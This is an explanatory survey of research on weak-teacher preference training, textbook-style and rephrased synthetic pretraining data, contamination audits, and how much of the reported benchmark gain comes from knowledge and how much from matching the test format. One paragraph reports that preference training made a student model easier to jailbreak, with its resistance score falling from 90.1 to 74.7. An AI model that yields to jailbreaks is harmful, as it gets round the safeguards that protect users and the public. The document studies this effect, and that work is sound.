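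Language models trained on much the same web text are unlikely to have random errors. In the same example, if the worse teacher's errors are unrelated to the student's, the condition fails when the cosine between the better teacher's error direction and the student's is above about 0.25. An error that all three models share does no harm if the worse teacher has it at least as strongly as the better one, but training won't correct it if both teachers have it equally.

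The formulas also predict a very small gain. With unrelated errors, the student in this example peaks at about 80.2% accuracy. If training continues indefinitely, it ends up pointing along v and its accuracy falls to about 57%, below both teachers. This explains how weak teachers can point a better student in the right direction, but not why a language model gains six points. The language model may already have been able to do better, and the pairs may have made it use that ability more often.

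### Did the student learn style?

Geng and colleagues showed that the method works on style alone. They took a model that used about 6 bold section headings per answer and trained it to prefer answers with 3 headings over answers with 2. The model then produced 81 headings per answer, turning nearly every word into one. When they instead trained it to imitate the 3-heading answers, its average fell to 4.4. Preference tuning amplified the difference between the answers, taking the model far past the number of headings in either.

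The main experiment was not repeated with style held constant, so style can't be ruled out as a cause of its gains. The preferred answers averaged 709 tokens and the rejected ones 777, which is evidence against a simple preference for length. The preferred answers also had a more varied vocabulary. The researchers suspect that the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it hit the length limit. If so, the student may partly have learned to avoid repetition.

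In some of the pairs they read, only the larger model was correct. In others, it gave more detail or reasoned in steps while the smaller model gave just an answer. Reasoning in steps is partly a matter of form, but it can lead to more correct answers, so a gain in mathematics could start with a change of format. The benchmark results are similarly mixed. About a third of the total gain came from AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers and style can matter a great deal. Scores on the other ten benchmarks rose by about 4.4 points on average, including 11.4 on a mathematics test and 3.3 on MMLU, two tests that are harder to improve through tone alone.

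The student also became easier to jailbreak, and its average score for resistance fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the standard dataset also lowered the score, to 79.1, so the prompts may be partly responsible. But the larger of the two small models was easier to jailbreak than the smaller one (57.6 compared with 71.1), and Geng and colleagues suspect that the student learned this difference along with the useful ones.

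### When a source difference carries information about content

A model can learn that a source is reliable only if it can check the source against other text. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, the questions and answers provided that check. On the web, the check is mostly whether other pages agree. If most pages about wings repeat the mistake about the rejoining airstreams, the forum that corrects it will look unreliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that common misunderstandings and conspiracy theories could mislead models in this way.

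A source's reliability on claims the model can check must also predict its reliability on claims the model can't check. Joshi and colleagues' model went wrong when each agent was right about different operators, and real sources are also often more reliable on some topics than others. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) notes that work on an earlier benchmark, Learn2Discern, identified this as a limit of rating whole sources. A single label would cover an encyclopedia's articles on both aerodynamics and a living politician, even though the article on the politician might deserve much less trust.

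A difference between paired answers teaches reliability only if the better source is better on the same prompts and its remaining errors aren't ones the student already tends to make. Because both answers address the same request, topic can't separate them as it can with ordinary source labels, but style still can. The student learns to do more of whatever the preferred source does more often, and a discriminator reward creates the same pressure. The difference is therefore most useful when the two sources write alike, or when the better source's style helps it get answers right, as working in steps can. Even then, the amount of training matters, since the student in the mathematical example improves only briefly before the teachers' errors take over.

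## What do textbook-style and rephrased data change, and how large are the reported gains?

A developer who wants text in the style of a trusted source can find it or have a language model write it. Reports of gains from "textbook-quality" data cover three methods. In selection, the developer keeps web pages that look educational, as Penedo and colleagues did for FineWeb-Edu. In generation, a language model writes textbooks from scratch on chosen topics. In rewriting, a language model puts existing documents into another style. Selection and generation produce textbook-style data, and rewriting produces rephrased data.

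An invented forum post about wings might go through two rewrites. The words in bold carry the claim, which stays constant.

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | not a physicist but **the top air gets to the back b4 the bottom air**!! 3 replies, share |
| Encyclopedic prose | **Air flowing over a wing reaches the trailing edge before the air flowing beneath it.** |
| Question and answer | Question: Does the air above a wing reach the trailing edge at the same time as the air below? Answer: No, **the upper stream arrives first.** |

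A model could learn the same fact from any of these. The rewrites change the spelling, clutter and register, and the last version is also worded like a yes-or-no test question, so it gives the model practice at answering questions. Neither rewrite involves checking the claim, so if the post had wrongly said that both streams arrive together, a faithful rewrite would repeat the mistake in better prose.

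### Four possible causes of a gain

Text written by a language model may include facts that are missing from the web text. It may be cleaner, so that less of the training data consists of navigation menus and typos. It may state a fact in several ways, whereas repeating a page only repeats the same wording. It may also match the format of the tests. The recipes differ in which of these changes they can make.

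| Possible cause | Selection | Generation | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| New facts from the generator | No | Yes | Only where the model corrects or adds something |
| Cleaner text | Yes, by discarding messy pages | Yes | Yes |
| More varied statements of a fact | No | Yes, where it covers facts already in the web text | Yes, if the original stays in the data |
| Test-like form | Only if the filter favours it | Yes, especially with exercises | Yes, especially as questions and answers |

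Selection and generation also change the mix of topics, which rewriting mostly leaves alone.

### phi-1 and the contamination dispute

Microsoft trained phi-1, a model for writing Python code, on both selected and generated data. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 code samples for their value to a student learning basic coding. They trained a classifier on the ratings and used it to select about 6 billion tokens of code. GPT-3.5 generated just under 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks and about 180 million tokens of exercises. Each exercise is a description of a function to be written in code, and the 164 problems in HumanEval, the main test, have the same form.

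A small version of the model solved 12.2% of HumanEval after training on unfiltered code, 17.7% after training on the selected code, and 20.1% after adding the textbooks. The full 1.3-billion-parameter model solved 29% before training on the exercises and 50.6% afterwards. The exercises produced by far the largest gain, though they made up less than 3% of the data.

Such a jump could be due to contamination, meaning that the training data contained the test problems or close copies of them. Gunasekar and colleagues searched for 13-word runs that appeared in both and found only four, all false alarms. They then removed 42,500 of the 879,500 exercises because their code resembled a test problem's in meaning and structure, and retrained the model. They compared both versions with StarCoder, a model about 12 times as large.

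| HumanEval problems | phi-1 | phi-1 retrained | StarCoder, with a helpful prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 with a close match in the exercises | 81.7% | 74.6% | 57.7% |
| 93 without one | 26.9% | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| All 164 | 50.6% | 50.6% | 41.5% |

The retrained model did as well overall as the original, so phi-1 didn't need those exercises. But nearly all of the retrained model's lead over StarCoder came from the kinds of problem the exercises had covered. When the researchers removed about 40% of the exercises, the retrained model still beat StarCoder overall, by 45.1% to 41.5%, but trailed it on the 48 problems least like the exercises. These results fit intensive practice on a narrow type of task better than they fit copying.

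A separate team that had not seen the exercises wrote 50 unusual problems in HumanEval's format, and GPT-4 graded the answers. phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%. Gunasekar and colleagues call phi-1's score significantly higher, but it led by only one point, compared with 17 points on HumanEval in the same comparison (where StarCoder had no special prompt). Matching a much larger model on new problems is still a considerable result. Training on the exercises also raised phi-1's score on these problems, from 37% to 52%.

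### phi-1.5: selected text against generated text

In *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) chose 20,000 topics and generated about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like text on common sense and general knowledge. They trained one model of 1.3 billion parameters almost entirely on generated text, one on selected web text and code, and one on a mixture. These models allow a rough comparison between two of the recipes.

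The model trained on selected web text averaged 52.9% over five common-sense tests. Falcon-RW, a model of the same size trained on the full web collection that supplied most of the selected text, averaged 51.2%. The model trained on generated text averaged 64.4%, and the one trained on a mixture of the two averaged 64.2%. Selection therefore seems to have added about 2 points and generation about 11 more, although Falcon-RW came from another team and differed in other ways. Generation gave no gain on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely continuation of a passage. The model trained on generated text scored 47.6% and the one trained on selected web text 47.8%. Li, Bubeck and colleagues say this test arguably relies more on memorised knowledge.

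The comparison can't separate four possible causes of the gains. The generated text contained a larger model's knowledge, was clean, and included exercises with answers. The researchers tentatively attribute phi-1.5's ability to follow instructions to those exercises. They also chose the topics, and later researchers questioned whether the gains came from that choice or from the quality of the text.

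### WRAP: the same documents in another style

Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *Rephrasing the Web*, tried to remove the choice of topics by rewriting ordinary web pages. Their method, called WRAP, used Mistral-7B, a small open model, to rewrite passages from the web collection C4 in four styles:

- easy text that a toddler could understand;
- "medium" text in the style of Wikipedia;
- hard text in terse, abstruse language;
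- questions and answers.

They kept each passage under 300 tokens because the rewriting model lost information when it rephrased longer ones. They mixed the rewrites with the original pages in equal parts so the trained model would also learn to handle typos and clutter.

Maini and colleagues report that WRAP speeds up training about threefold. On eight tests of general understanding, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on both original and rewritten pages averaged 49.4%, compared with 47.4% for one trained on the original pages alone. Using twice as many original pages didn't close the gap (47.3%). The reported speed-up excludes the compute needed for rewriting. They estimate that producing 85 billion rewritten tokens took about 25,000 GPU hours, against about 6,000 to train one model of this size (their stated training speed implies nearer 11,000). At that rate, rewriting saves compute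 overall only for larger models, or when a developer reuses the text for many models. But they argue that a smaller rewriting model and faster software could reduce the compute enough to make rewriting worthwhile even for a model of this size.

Maini and colleagues say the rewrites help because they contain styles close to those of the tests and because they are of higher quality than web text. They also say that rephrasing can't impart new knowledge and only helps a model learn faster. That claim is hard to reconcile with their result on TruthfulQA, the test about common misconceptions. For a model trained only on rewrites, the TruthfulQA score rose from 34.1% to 44.0%, which accounts for about 60% of the model's total gain over the eight tests. The researchers suggest that the rewriting model may have corrected misconceptions, which would amount to adding facts.

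To check whether rewriting added information, they compared numerical representations of the original and rewritten passages and found them very similar. But a post saying that the two airstreams arrive together would probably also look similar to its correction, so the check could easily miss a changed fact.

### Cosmopedia and Nemotron-CC

Researchers soon scaled up both recipes. Cosmopedia, an open 2024 collection, uses the generation recipe. The open model Mixtral-8x7B wrote its 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories from prompts based on web pages.

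For Nemotron-CC, Su and colleagues produced about 1.9 trillion tokens by rewriting pages. They rewrote low-scoring pages in Wikipedia style to remove noise and errors. For high-scoring pages, they added four other forms: varied question-and-answer pairs, condensed passages, extracted knowledge, and lists of key facts. The questions included yes-or-no and multiple-choice formats, which many benchmarks also use.

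The measured gains were modest. In 8-billion-parameter models, replacing low-scoring pages with rewrites raised the average over ten tests from 52.5 to 54.0. MMLU fell from 48.2 to 47.1, and Su and colleagues suggest that such drops may reflect misinformation introduced by the rewriting. In a second experiment, replacing four of the model's eight passes over the high-scoring pages with rewrites raised the average from 55.8 to 56.7. Some of that gain may come from repeating the same pages less often.

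Su and colleagues did not check the rewrites for accuracy or remove test questions from the dataset. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) includes a faulty rewrite of a page advertising a Porsche engine cooler that "bolts in stock location". Mistral-7B turned this phrase into a question about where the bolts would be. It also asked for the cooling area of the stock unit and answered "100% more cooling area than the stock unit". The rewrite looks like good question-and-answer text, but two of its questions don't match their answers.

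### Rephrased and textbook data, alone and mixed

Kang and colleagues, mostly at Meta, trained more than 1,000 models to compare the recipes under the same conditions. They used Mistral-7B to produce Wikipedia-style and question-and-answer rewrites, and textbooks with ten chapters and exercises. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, using each type of data alone and in mixtures with unfiltered web text. They then measured the models' loss on existing text such as books, patents and scientific papers.

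| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rewrites only | No clear advantage, and worse for larger models |
| Textbooks only | Notably worse |
| One-third rewrites, two-thirds web text | Same loss 5 to 10 times sooner at larger data budgets |
| One-third textbooks, two-thirds web text | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two-thirds textbooks, one-third web text | Worse |

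The best share of Wikipedia-style rewrites in the training mix stayed near 30% at every size tested, while the best share of question-and-answer rewrites fell from about 50% in small runs towards 30% in larger ones. Textbooks helped little in small runs, where their best share was often under 5%. With a fixed amount of data, the advantage of the one-third textbook mixture over web text appeared to shrink as models grew, but that trend relies on extrapolating beyond the models the researchers trained.

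A speed-up of 5 to 10 times sounds larger than the improvement it describes. Kang and colleagues model the loss of a model trained on D tokens as

L(D) = B / D^β + E,

where E is a floor that more data can't lower, and B and β are fitted numbers. Suppose that β is 0.3, E is 2.0, and training on web text has brought the loss down to 2.2. Ten times as much web text would halve the remaining 0.2, because 10^0.3 is about 2. A mixture that reaches 2.1 with the original number of tokens would therefore count as ten times faster, although its loss is less than 5% lower.

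These results complement the benchmark scores because practice at answering questions doesn't improve a model's loss on patents and books. But, as the researchers acknowledge, loss doesn't measure whether a model answers correctly. Unfiltered web text is also an easy baseline to beat.

### BeyondWeb and the choice of rephraser

The DatologyAI Team (2025) reports in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* that the developers of several leading models, including Kimi K2 and GPT-5, have said they used or benefited from rephrased data. *RePro* (2025) describes two variants. In ProX, a small model writes editing programs to clean up pages, and in ReWire, a large model reasons before it rewrites. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) argues for organising generated textbooks at the level of the whole book.

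DatologyAI's paper presents BeyondWeb, a method that rewrites text in several styles and formats. The company sells a data curation platform that includes BeyondWeb, so it has a commercial interest in the results. In the paper's main comparison, models with 8 billion parameters averaged 56.6% over 14 tests when trained on web text alone. When trained on 60% ordinary web text and 40% synthetic text, they averaged 58.4% with WRAP-style questions and answers, 58.6% with Cosmopedia, 61.1% with Nemotron-CC's best synthetic text and 63.7% with BeyondWeb. WRAP's rewrites came from ordinary pages, while Nemotron-CC's and BeyondWeb's came from selected ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rewriting method.

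A smaller experiment suggests that rewriting mattered more than selection. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on half selected and half ordinary web text scored 45.6%. Rewriting the ordinary half raised the score to 48.6%, and replacing that half with rewrites of selected pages raised it only slightly more, to 49.2%.

DatologyAI also tested whether a better language model makes a better rephraser. Four models rewrote web text with the same prompt, and the company trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each set of rewrites plus an equal amount of selected web text. The rewrites brought gains of 3.4 to 4.4 points over the baseline of 45.5%.

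| Rephraser | Its own benchmark score | Score of the model trained on its rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 59.6% | 49.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 66.0% | 48.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 66.6% | 49.5% |

The baseline model apparently saw the same web text twice, which could slightly inflate the gains, but in a related experiment, using fresh web text instead of repeating it added only 0.7 points. The rephraser with the lowest benchmark score produced the most useful text, so a benchmark score is a poor guide to a rephraser's value. However, four models with a spread of one point are not enough to conclude that weaker models rephrase better.

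Using a larger model to rephrase the text helped up to a point. Rewrites by Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters led to scores of 47.3%, 48.8% and 49.2%. Kang and colleagues also found an 8-billion-parameter Llama better than a 3-billion one, but a 70-billion one was no better than the 8-billion one for questions and answers and worse for Wikipedia style. Larger models usually know more, so if the gain from rewriting came mainly from new facts, the 70-billion-parameter model should have produced the best text. Extra knowledge seems to add little once a rephraser is skilled enough to follow the instructions and keep the content intact.

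## How much of the gain from rephrased data is knowledge and how much is format match?

A model trained on rephrased pages might score higher because it learned more from them, or because they were formatted like the tests. If a model was trained on the question-and-answer rewrite of the forum post about wings, we can't tell from a correct answer about the two airstreams whether the knowledge or the format helped.

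Rewording may increase the new model's knowledge even if the rewriter adds no facts, by helping the model learn what was already in the original text.

### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations lead to different expectations in four situations. Closed-book recall means answering from memory, with no supporting text in the prompt.

| Situation | If the model knows more | If the format matches |
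|---|---|---|
| Closed-book recall | Gains on facts from the rewritten pages, and little change on other facts | Gains on any stored fact, provided the question has the familiar form |
| A test in an unfamiliar format | The gain remains | The gain shrinks or disappears |
| Comparison between tasks | Largest gains where answers depend on facts in the pages | Largest gains where the test resembles the rewrites |
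| After every model gets the same task practice | The gain remains | The gain disappears |

Most real gains will come from both knowledge and format match, and some results are consistent with either explanation. The most useful experiments therefore keep the source pages fixed and change only their form.

### One source, many formats

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) ran a large set of such experiments to design FinePhrase, an open collection of 486 billion rephrased tokens. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens each. In the standard set-up, half of the text was web pages that the FineWeb-Edu classifier had scored 4 or 5, and the other half was rewrites of pages from the same collection. Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, wrote the rewrites. The researchers varied only the rewriting prompt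 and averaged the results over 12 benchmarks. Their main baseline was DCLM, the filtered web dataset from *DataComp-LM*.

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Source pages and math word problems with solutions | 15.31 |
| Source pages and tables, each with a question and answer | 14.83 |
| Source pages and varied question-and-answer pairs | 14.58 |
| Source pages and lists of frequently asked questions (FAQs) | 14.45 |
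| Source pages and step-by-step tutorials | 14.30 |
| DCLM | 13.77 |
| Source pages and Wikipedia-style rewrites | 13.14 |
| Source pages alone | 11.82 |

These scores are useful only for comparing the models with each other, because they are not ordinary percentages of correct answers. Every model scored below 10 on HellaSwag, for instance, where guessing among the four endings would get about 25% right.

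Wikipedia-style rewrites raised the average by 1.32 points over the source pages alone, and math problems raised it by a further 2.17. The same model produced both kinds of rewrite from the same pages, so about 60% of the gain from math problems depended on the form of the rewrite. We can't attribute all of that share to format match, because worked solutions may also teach a model to reason in steps, which would help it on tests in any format. But the share is also hard to attribute to facts, because a word problem leaves out most of the information on its source page.

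The differences are too large to be due to chance. When Niklaus and colleagues varied the random seeds in a separate check with tables, the average moved by less than half a point, while the gain from rephrasing was about five points.

The content of the pages mattered too. The researchers wrote tutorials from pages that the FineWeb-Edu classifier had scored 0 or 1, and mixed them with the usual high-scoring pages. A model trained on this mix scored 12.99, compared with 14.30 when the tutorials came from high-scoring pages. With the form held constant, better source pages raised the score by 1.31 points. Those pages may have contained more accurate information, or just more of the school subjects that the benchmarks cover.

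Correctness seems to have mattered surprisingly little. When the researchers checked the equations in 10,000 math rewrites from each of several small models, 78.9% of Qwen 3's were right, but only 57.3% of SmolLM2's. Nearly a quarter of SmolLM2's math problems contained no digits at all. Yet training on SmolLM2's rewrites gave a higher average score across the four new formats (math problems, tables, FAQs and tutorials), 16.55 compared with 14.49 for Qwen 3's. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of SmolLM2's rewrites. Its 10,000 math problems had 1,897 different openings, while Qwen 3's had only 40. SmolLM2's developers had also trained it on rewriting tasks, so it may have been better at rewriting in other ways.

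### Do tables help with table tests?

If format match explains the gains, rephrasing pages as tables should help most with questions about tables, and rephrasing them as math problems should help most with math. The benchmark results in the next table, given as changes from the source pages alone, partly fit this prediction. SQuAD v2 contains questions about a passage the model can read, WikiTableQuestions covers tables from Wikipedia, and ARC-Easy and GSM8K are the school science and math tests from earlier sections.

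| Rewritten as | SQuAD v2 | ARC-Easy | WikiTableQuestions | GSM8K | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math problems | +19.3 | +3.4 | +5.3 | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| Tables | +12.8 | +5.5 | +6.6 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| FAQs | +15.7 | +4.3 | +1.8 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Tutorials | +11.0 | +4.0 | +2.3 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| Wikipedia style | +8.4 | +2.2 | +1.4 | −0.4 | −0.1 |

Tables brought the largest gain on WikiTableQuestions, and only math problems clearly helped with GSM8K. But math problems helped almost as much as tables did on WikiTableQuestions, and every format brought its largest gain on SQuAD v2, which accounts for nearly half of the math format's total gain. SQuAD v2 supplies a passage that contains the answer (unless the question has none), so a model needs few facts of its own. It has to find the relevant words and repeat them, and pages rewritten with questions and answers show how to do this.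 The largest gain in the study is therefore poor evidence of new knowledge.

Format match is a weaker explanation for the gains on ARC-Easy, because its questions draw on school science. All five formats helped there, including Wikipedia style, which contains no questions. Format match fits the results better on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Tables raised its score by 3.8 points and Wikipedia-style prose by only 0.2, although both came from the same pages. Maini and colleagues also found uneven gains in models with 350 million parameters. Adding question-and-answer rewrites raised scores on SciQ and PubMedQA, two science tests, but left MMLU at about 23%. That is no better than guessing, so the MMLU result can't show whether the models gained knowledge.

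The emphasis on SQuAD v2 also affects how to interpret a result about rewriter size. With the math format, rewrites by the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model led to a higher average than rewrites by the 27-billion-parameter one (15.31 compared with 14.76). With the larger rewriter, the SQuAD v2 score fell from 53.8 to 42.1, while the GSM8K score rose from 12.4 to 14.3. The 11 benchmarks other than SQuAD v2 averaged 11.3 for the larger rewriter and 11.1 for the smaller. The larger rewriter, which surely knows more, did produce text that was better for math, so its lower overall average is not strong evidence against knowledge as a source of the gain.

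Niklaus and colleagues warn that the general quality of training data is different from how well it matches the format of benchmarks. Rephrased data trailed DCLM on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday common sense, and they suggest that rewriting removes some of the variety of natural text. Part of the gap was already there in the source pages, which scored 7.5 on HellaSwag compared with DCLM's 9.3. Rewriting seems to lower the score further, since models trained only on rewrites in the four new formats scored between 6.1 and 7.0, and mixing the source pages back in reversed the drop.

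### Could the rewrites contain the test questions?

Contamination would be a simpler explanation than either knowledge or format. To check for it, Niklaus and colleagues took a sample of 5 billion tokens from each dataset and flagged every document that shared ten consecutive words with any test item. They flagged an average of 735 documents per billion tokens in the rewrites and 841 in the source pages. Even in the worst combination of prompt and rewriter, they flagged only 0.057% of documents.

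More than 80% of the matches involved MMLU-Redux (a corrected version of MMLU), HellaSwag or WikiTableQuestions. The largest gain was on SQuAD v2, which isn't among them, so copied questions are unlikely to explain the main result. The comparison with the source pages provides limited reassurance, because a faithful rewrite of a page containing a test question could keep the question and answer without sharing the ten consecutive words that the search depends on. DCLM also had only 365 matches per billion tokens, about half as many as the rewrites.

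An audit that searches training data for test items doesn't detect format match. A million new reading-comprehension questions could include no test items and still prepare a model for a reading-comprehension test.

### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this kind of preparation "training on the test task". The term covers any use of knowledge about the tests during training, such as adding question-and-answer templates or choosing data by its effect on benchmark scores. They argue that this makes comparisons between models misleading, though they don't regard it as cheating.

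Their evidence came from 56 base models, meaning models that developers had not yet trained to follow instructions. The models ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The researchers divided them into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after it, when developers had begun to report using instruction data and benchmark feedback. They then fitted the formula

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

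A is a model's accuracy, C is its training compute, and r is the accuracy of guessing. The constant c is the point where models begin to do better than guessing, and α is how fast they improve after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. That advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

They corrected for this by fine-tuning every model on the same practice data before testing it. The data was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 worked math problems for GSM8K. Afterwards θ was about half a point on both tests, which is not statistically significant. Most of the change came from the older models, some of which had scored at chance level before making double-digit gains.

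The researchers checked the method by creating a gap on purpose. They fine-tuned some of the older models on the practice data, which put those models ahead of untouched copies by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. After they trained both groups on the practice data, the lead shrank to 0.6 points on each test.

The researchers also changed the format of the tests. In a cloze evaluation, they measure the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options, and count the most probable answer as its choice. On ARC-Challenge (a set of harder science questions) and HellaSwag, which normally use this method, newer and older models of equal compute performed about equally well. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice with lettered options, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. On MMLU, which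 normally uses lettered options, switching to cloze reduced their lead from about 7 points to under 1. Both versions tested the same facts, so the newer models' advantage lay mostly in handling lettered options.

A gain on multiple-choice MMLU is weak evidence of knowledge when the rewrites include multiple-choice questions, as some of Su and colleagues' did. Niklaus and colleagues used cloze evaluation, so practice at picking letters can't explain their results. Their models could still have benefited from practice with short questions and direct answers.

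The correction has its own weakness, because six hundred thousand worked problems may teach a model a good deal of math as well as the format. An older model that catches up after training on them may have learned math that the newer model already knew.

The choice of practice data also matters. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned the same small math model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by more than 16 percentage points depending on the dataset. They proposed a form of practice that needs no separate training set. The model first practises on one labelled example by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers. It then practises on the unlabelled test questions, with rewards for answers that match the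 majority of its own attempts. Changing the labelled example changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Wang and Heckel applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and several models that other teams had fine-tuned from it. In the original papers, the fine-tuned models beat the base model by an average of 27 points. Once all the models had the same practice, the average lead nearly vanished. Only DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had trained on answers from a much stronger model, stayed consistently ahead. Text from a stronger model can therefore teach something that a little practice can't replace, as the knowledge explanation also predicts for rephrased data. But those answers contained a strong model's reasoning on hard problems, which a small model's rewrite of a web page doesn't contain.

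### Selecting pages that resemble the tests

Developers can also match their data to the tests without rewriting anything. Mizrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, did so openly with benchmark-targeted ranking. They took examples from the benchmarks' training sets and used an embedding model to rank 10 million web documents by similarity to each example. A document's score was its best rank for any example, so it could score well by closely resembling just one. They then trained a fastText classifier to recognise the top-scoring tenth and used it to filter the full collection.

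Across more than 500 models, this selection matched DCLM's accuracy with a little under half the compute and improved results on nine of the ten target benchmarks. The selected pages were not near copies of the questions, since even top-ranked documents had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to the nearest benchmark example, where 1 would mean identical embeddings.

No model rewrote these pages, so a rewriter's knowledge can't explain the gain. But embedding similarity reflects subject as well as form, so the selected pages may also have contained more of the facts needed for the tests. In a second experiment, Mizrahi and colleagues selected pages by their similarity to 39 other benchmarks and tested the resulting models on the original ten, where they still matched or beat the DCLM baseline. Targeting the ten benchmarks directly gave the best scores on them but weakened broader abilities.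 Only part of the gain from matching therefore carries over to tests the developer didn't target.

### Lower loss on ordinary web text

The strongest evidence against a pure format explanation comes from measurements that involve no questions. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) started with only 200 million tokens of web text and trained 300-million-parameter models on it for as many passes as helped. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a larger open model, to rewrite each page in the style of Wikipedia up to 32 times. They then measured the loss on web pages kept out of training.

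The best loss fell from 3.55 with the original pages alone to 3.41 with 32 rewrites of each page mixed in. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the model assigned about 15% more probability to the correct next token on average. Kim and colleagues estimate that reaching this loss without rewrites would take 1.48 times as much web text. Accuracy on three common benchmarks also rose by an average of 5%.

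Wikipedia-style text resembles neither ordinary web pages nor test questions, so the rewrites made the training data less like the text on which the researchers measured the loss. If only format mattered, this would have raised the loss. Kang and colleagues' mixtures lowered the loss on books and patents, which also suggests that format match does not explain the gain.

A lower loss still doesn't prove that the model learned more facts, since it could also come from better grammar or better predictions of how a page develops. If facts did contribute, some may have come from the rewriter, which had trained on far more than 200 million tokens. Kim and colleagues discuss this possibility and argue that copying a stronger model's abilities is not the whole explanation. Their models also trained repeatedly on a very small collection, and new wording probably helps more in that situation than when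 a developer has plenty of fresh text.

One of their variations shows that part of the gain comes from how the text is arranged, rather than from facts or test format. In the basic method, they shuffled the rewrites among all the other documents. In the variation, they joined all the rewrites of a page into one long "megadoc" with the original page at the end. The sentences were the same, but the estimated saving in web text rose from 1.48 times to 1.64 times. The researchers suspect that predicting a detailed page from its simpler rewrites is useful training. In another method, the rewriter inserted explanations between the parts of a page, and the saving rose to 1.80 times.

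### When format gives access to stored knowledge

A model may also have learned a fact but fail to produce it when a test question is phrased in an unfamiliar way. Training on questions and answers would then raise its score without teaching it the fact. This gain is format match by the definition used here, but it is useful to anyone who wants the model to answer questions.

The older models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested, for example, began to beat guessing on MMLU without practice only at about the scale of Pythia 6.9B, which has 6.9 billion parameters. After 64,000 practice questions, the threshold fell to about the scale of a model with 410 million. The practice questions came from other benchmarks and were largely reading comprehension, so the smaller models can't have learned most of the history, law and science in MMLU from them and must have picked up much of it earlier.

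Wang and Heckel found something similar in medicine. Base models did badly on a benchmark of real hospital cases, but after training with one labelled case and their own majority votes, their accuracy was comparable to that of human doctors. A model can't learn to diagnose from a single case, though the voting may have improved its judgment as well as its grasp of the format.

The demands of a test can also hide ability earlier in training. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) reports tests on OLMo 7B, an open model, at several points during training. The model succeeded at analogies earlier when it had to choose between two answers than when it had to produce one.

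In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed outside knowledge completely. They had Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, write about 5 million tokens of text with no prompt, then trained it on that text. Its scores rose on tests of science, common sense, math and code, although some of the math gains faded as training continued. An equal amount of ordinary text didn't produce the same improvement in math and code. Because the model had written the text itself, the researchers conclude that the training brought out abilities it already had.

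The same procedure did not improve a small Llama model's math and made its code worse, so it can't create an ability that the original training left out. The text's subject matter doesn't seem to explain the gains either. When Alemohammad and colleagues divided Qwen's text by its similarity to GSM8K questions, both parts raised the GSM8K score equally. This is evidence against the gains coming from a close match with the test, but this kind of similarity reflects meaning more than layout, and the experiment did not involve rephrased web pages.

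If rephrased data works mainly by giving access to stored facts, it is an inefficient way to do so. The MMLU practice set contained about 30 million tokens, while FinePhrase contains 486 billion. Rephrasing would be worth the extra work only if it also changed what the model stores. That is plausible, because a model trained on a fact in one sentence may learn only to complete that sentence, and training on many wordings may let it use the fact elsewhere.

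### An experiment that would divide the gain

An experimenter could separate these effects with invented facts, such as the history of a town that doesn't exist. The rewriting model would then have no knowledge of its own to add, and the new model couldn't have learned the answers anywhere else. Half of the training text would come from pages that state the facts, and half from unrelated pages. The experimenter would train four models of the same size on the same number of tokens in different forms, then give each a closed-book test on the facts. All four would then get the same practice on questions about other subjects and take the test again. The scores below are invented.

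| Pages with the facts | Unrelated pages | Score before practice | Score after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording, repeated | Original wording | 40 | 48 |
| Original wording, repeated | Questions and answers | 47 | 48 |
| Prose in many wordings | Original wording | 46 | 54 |
| Questions and answers | Original wording | 55 | 56 |

Turning the pages with the facts into questions and answers raises the score from 40 to 55. Doing the same to the unrelated pages raises it to 47, although the model has seen the facts only in their original wording. So 7 of the 15 points come from practice with the format, and the other 8 come from restating the facts themselves:

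55 − 40 = (47 − 40) + (55 − 47).

In the second test, which checks this division, the 7 points disappear after the shared practice and the 8 points remain. The prose rewrites, which contain no questions, keep a lead of 6 points over the repeated pages, so most of the lasting gain comes from varied wording. The model that read only the original wording also rises from 40 to 48. The practice contained none of the facts, so this model must already have stored the answers behind its improvement without being able to produce them.

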